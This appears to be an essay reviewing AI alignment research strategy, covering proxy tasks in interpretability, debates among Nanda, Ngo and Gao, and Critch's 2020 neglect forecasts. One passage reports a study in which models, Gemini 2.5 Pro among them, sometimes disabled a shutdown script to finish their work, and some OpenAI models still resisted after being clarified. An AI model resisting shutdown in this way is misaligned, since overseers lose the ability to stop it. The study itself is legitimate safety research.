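1. Choose a real goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers.
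2. Choose a proxy task that researchers can attempt on present models. Success at it should change their minds about whether they are closer to the real goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something new only if these fail.
4. Keep asking how the proxy could come apart from the goal, and replace it when it does.

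A lie detector might score perfectly on a test where models write "I should lie now" in their reasoning, and still miss every careful deception. Someone who knew this would not trust the detector more after a good score, so the test is a poor proxy.

The team showed the value of simple methods with a modern test resembling the off-switch puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. The researchers didn't need to look inside the network; when they stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's programming models still occasionally resisted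 despite the clarification.

Nanda and colleagues were wary of work on toy models and very small language models, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that larger systems do not share. They did not rule it out, but wanted a more convincing link to the real goal.

Applied honestly, their second step would have exposed several weak proxies. Once the test with altered backgrounds had shown how little robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 carried over, a few more points of it should not have changed anyone's mind about security. But the step relies on the researcher's own judgement of what would be convincing, and many who worked on those scores believed they were making AI safer. The procedure works better if a sceptic says in advance which result would be persuasive.

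Other critics worried about which research the doctrine would filter out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers must always beat simple baselines, work will survive because it beat them, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the small successes serve. A full understanding of networks might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, but the essay finds no comparable benefit in the pragmatic approach.

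### Fundamental science or small improvements

Ngo objected more broadly to Nanda and colleagues. He thought asking how each project will pay off steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, especially before he had worked it out. Ngo saw a generation of safety researchers who looked only for small reductions in risk, and said that whole parts of the field no longer aspired to solve alignment. He later clarified that he thought other work deserved this criticism more than Nanda's.

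One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so researchers who think such improvements could be enough should generally prefer them. A second participant agreed, and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought small improvements could greatly reduce the risk. Wei Dai, another long-standing participant in these debates, added that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the danger.

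The disagreement rests on whether combining partial measures reduces risk. If an unreliable monitor and an imperfect training method each catch some failures that the other misses, using both is safer than using one. Soares expects a single change in a system's abilities to defeat all such measures at once, in which case adding more would hardly help. Nanda and colleagues accepted that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. They thought it already attracted more people than its value justified, though they admitted this was hard to judge.

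In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argued that researchers can pursue deep understanding and still measure their progress. He compared pragmatic methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. He thought full understanding should also carry over better to future systems. Researchers can test a written explanation of a model, for example, by replacing the model's activations with ones predicted from the explanation and checking whether the model still works. By his account, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

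Gao's evidence of progress was a comparison with 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models designed to be easier to understand. A commenter also doubted that anyone could reach the goal, because being sure of an explanation would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, which contains far more detail than a human mind can hold.

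### Whether recasting was itself a mistake

Earlier disagreements were about which problems to study, but Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, criticised the years alignment researchers had spent putting their ideas into terms that machine learning researchers would accept. He thought this had mostly wasted time and sometimes confused the alignment researchers. In the older machine learning framework, people gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in plain English did not fit. Language models then made such ideas impossible to ignore, without anyone translating them into machine learning terms.

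He gave weak-to-strong generalisation as one example, and said he had criticised it inside OpenAI as unpromising from the start. He regrets not having said so publicly, and because he didn't, outsiders cannot count his criticism as a successful forecast. Another example was goal misgeneralisation. The name implies that there is one correct way to generalise from the training data and the agent got it wrong, but the deeper problem is that the data do not determine a correct way.

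The CoinRun experiments illustrate that deeper point, so the researchers did not miss the problem, though the name may be misleading. Ngo was less sure about a third example, out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt. He accepted that framing this idea in machine learning terms had led to interesting experiments. He also credited machine learning researchers with pushing alignment researchers to be more precise.

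### A forecast from 2020

Most of these judgements came after the results. One exception is a set of ratings that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published in 2020. He gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. The table shows the five areas closest to the cases here. A higher neglect score means that an area gets less attention than it should.

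| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective. He gave preference learning a low rating although he expected companies to use it successfully, to build products that people want and advertisements they click on. He thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He compared this worry to one he had in 2011, when he came to believe that deep learning was about to take off.

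Preference learning did take off two years later, with InstructGPT and ChatGPT. This is the best of his forecasts, although it looks less bold in his numbers because he already considered the area well attended in 2020. He was also right that commercial demand would drive it. Chat assistants became the main use, which is closer to the "products" he named than to the advertisements.

He expected side effects to stay fairly neglected, because harm with no single responsible party is hard to deal with legally. General impact penalties have indeed found little use. Companies now put considerable effort into stopping agents from deleting files, but someone is clearly responsible for those accidents, and he expected that kind to get attention first. He credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress on agent foundations, the theoretical work associated with it, and expected little growth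 elsewhere. MIRI later largely gave up on the approach, so the area stayed small, though not for the reason he gave.

The results for interpretability are the most mixed. It attracted far more researchers, as he predicted. He also expected companies to need it to keep improving their products, but they have released much more capable models without it. He scored it highly partly because he hoped transparent systems would help institutions trust and regulate one another, which the cases do not test. Dan Hendrycks had taken the opposite view by 2021, and says he left interpretability out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" because he doubted that researchers could reverse-engineer networks. Hendrycks's view has held up better on whether researchers could produce complete lists of a network's features.

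Robustness shows why neglect and success need separate scores. Critch thought companies would work on robustness anyway because their products depend on it. They did, but *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the problems not fully solved, even as models improve on several measures of alignment. The comparison is rough because Critch's category covered more than resistance to attackers.

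The helpfulness scores, which mattered most to him, remain untested. Checking them would require knowing how much each area had changed the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

### What a list of cases can prove

Any list of recastings leaves out most of the attempts. When a project produces nothing, its members usually move on without writing about it, as Alice did. Suppose researchers try 100 recastings and 20 prove useful. If people remember 18 of the useful ones and only 16 of the other 80, more than half of the remembered cases will be successes, although the true rate was one in five. Critics who collect notorious failures underestimate the success rate instead. Participants in the discussion of Wentworth's essay suggested that researchers publish their null results, which would help with both errors.

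The cases are not independent either. Amodei, Christiano and Olah each had a part in several of them, so a shared mistake or talent could affect many at once. There is also no good comparison group. Theoretical work has not solved the original problems, but far fewer people have tried that approach, so its supporters can reasonably say it never got the same chance.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the work had not been done. In *What just happened?*, Ngo warned how easily people invent a convenient version. Some researchers defended faster progress by arguing that it would use up the easy advances early and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. No outcome can refute this argument, because its defenders can always imagine a slower start that ended worse. The same applies to claims that a company would have built something unsafe if safety researchers had not helped.

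Christiano suggested a check on such claims in his exchange with Habryka. If people credit each of a dozen decisions with most of the growth in AI investment, the credits add up to far more than the total growth. This is a useful warning against exaggeration, but effects of this kind need not add up to 100%. If a lock needs two keys, removing either one leaves the door shut, so each key can be credited with the full effect. If two groups would each have developed RLHF, removing either one would have changed little, even though removing both would have delayed it. The estimated effect of safety researchers therefore depends on which other groups the comparison also removes.

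A single case can still refute a general claim. RLHF shows that a recasting can produce something developers use, and work on adversarial examples shows that scores can rise for years without bringing a solution closer. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that put back what a recasting left out, as when researchers let debate judges read the whole text or changed the backgrounds of the MNIST digits. Anyone can repeat such an experiment with and without the missing part, so its result does not depend on guesses about how research would have gone without the recasting.
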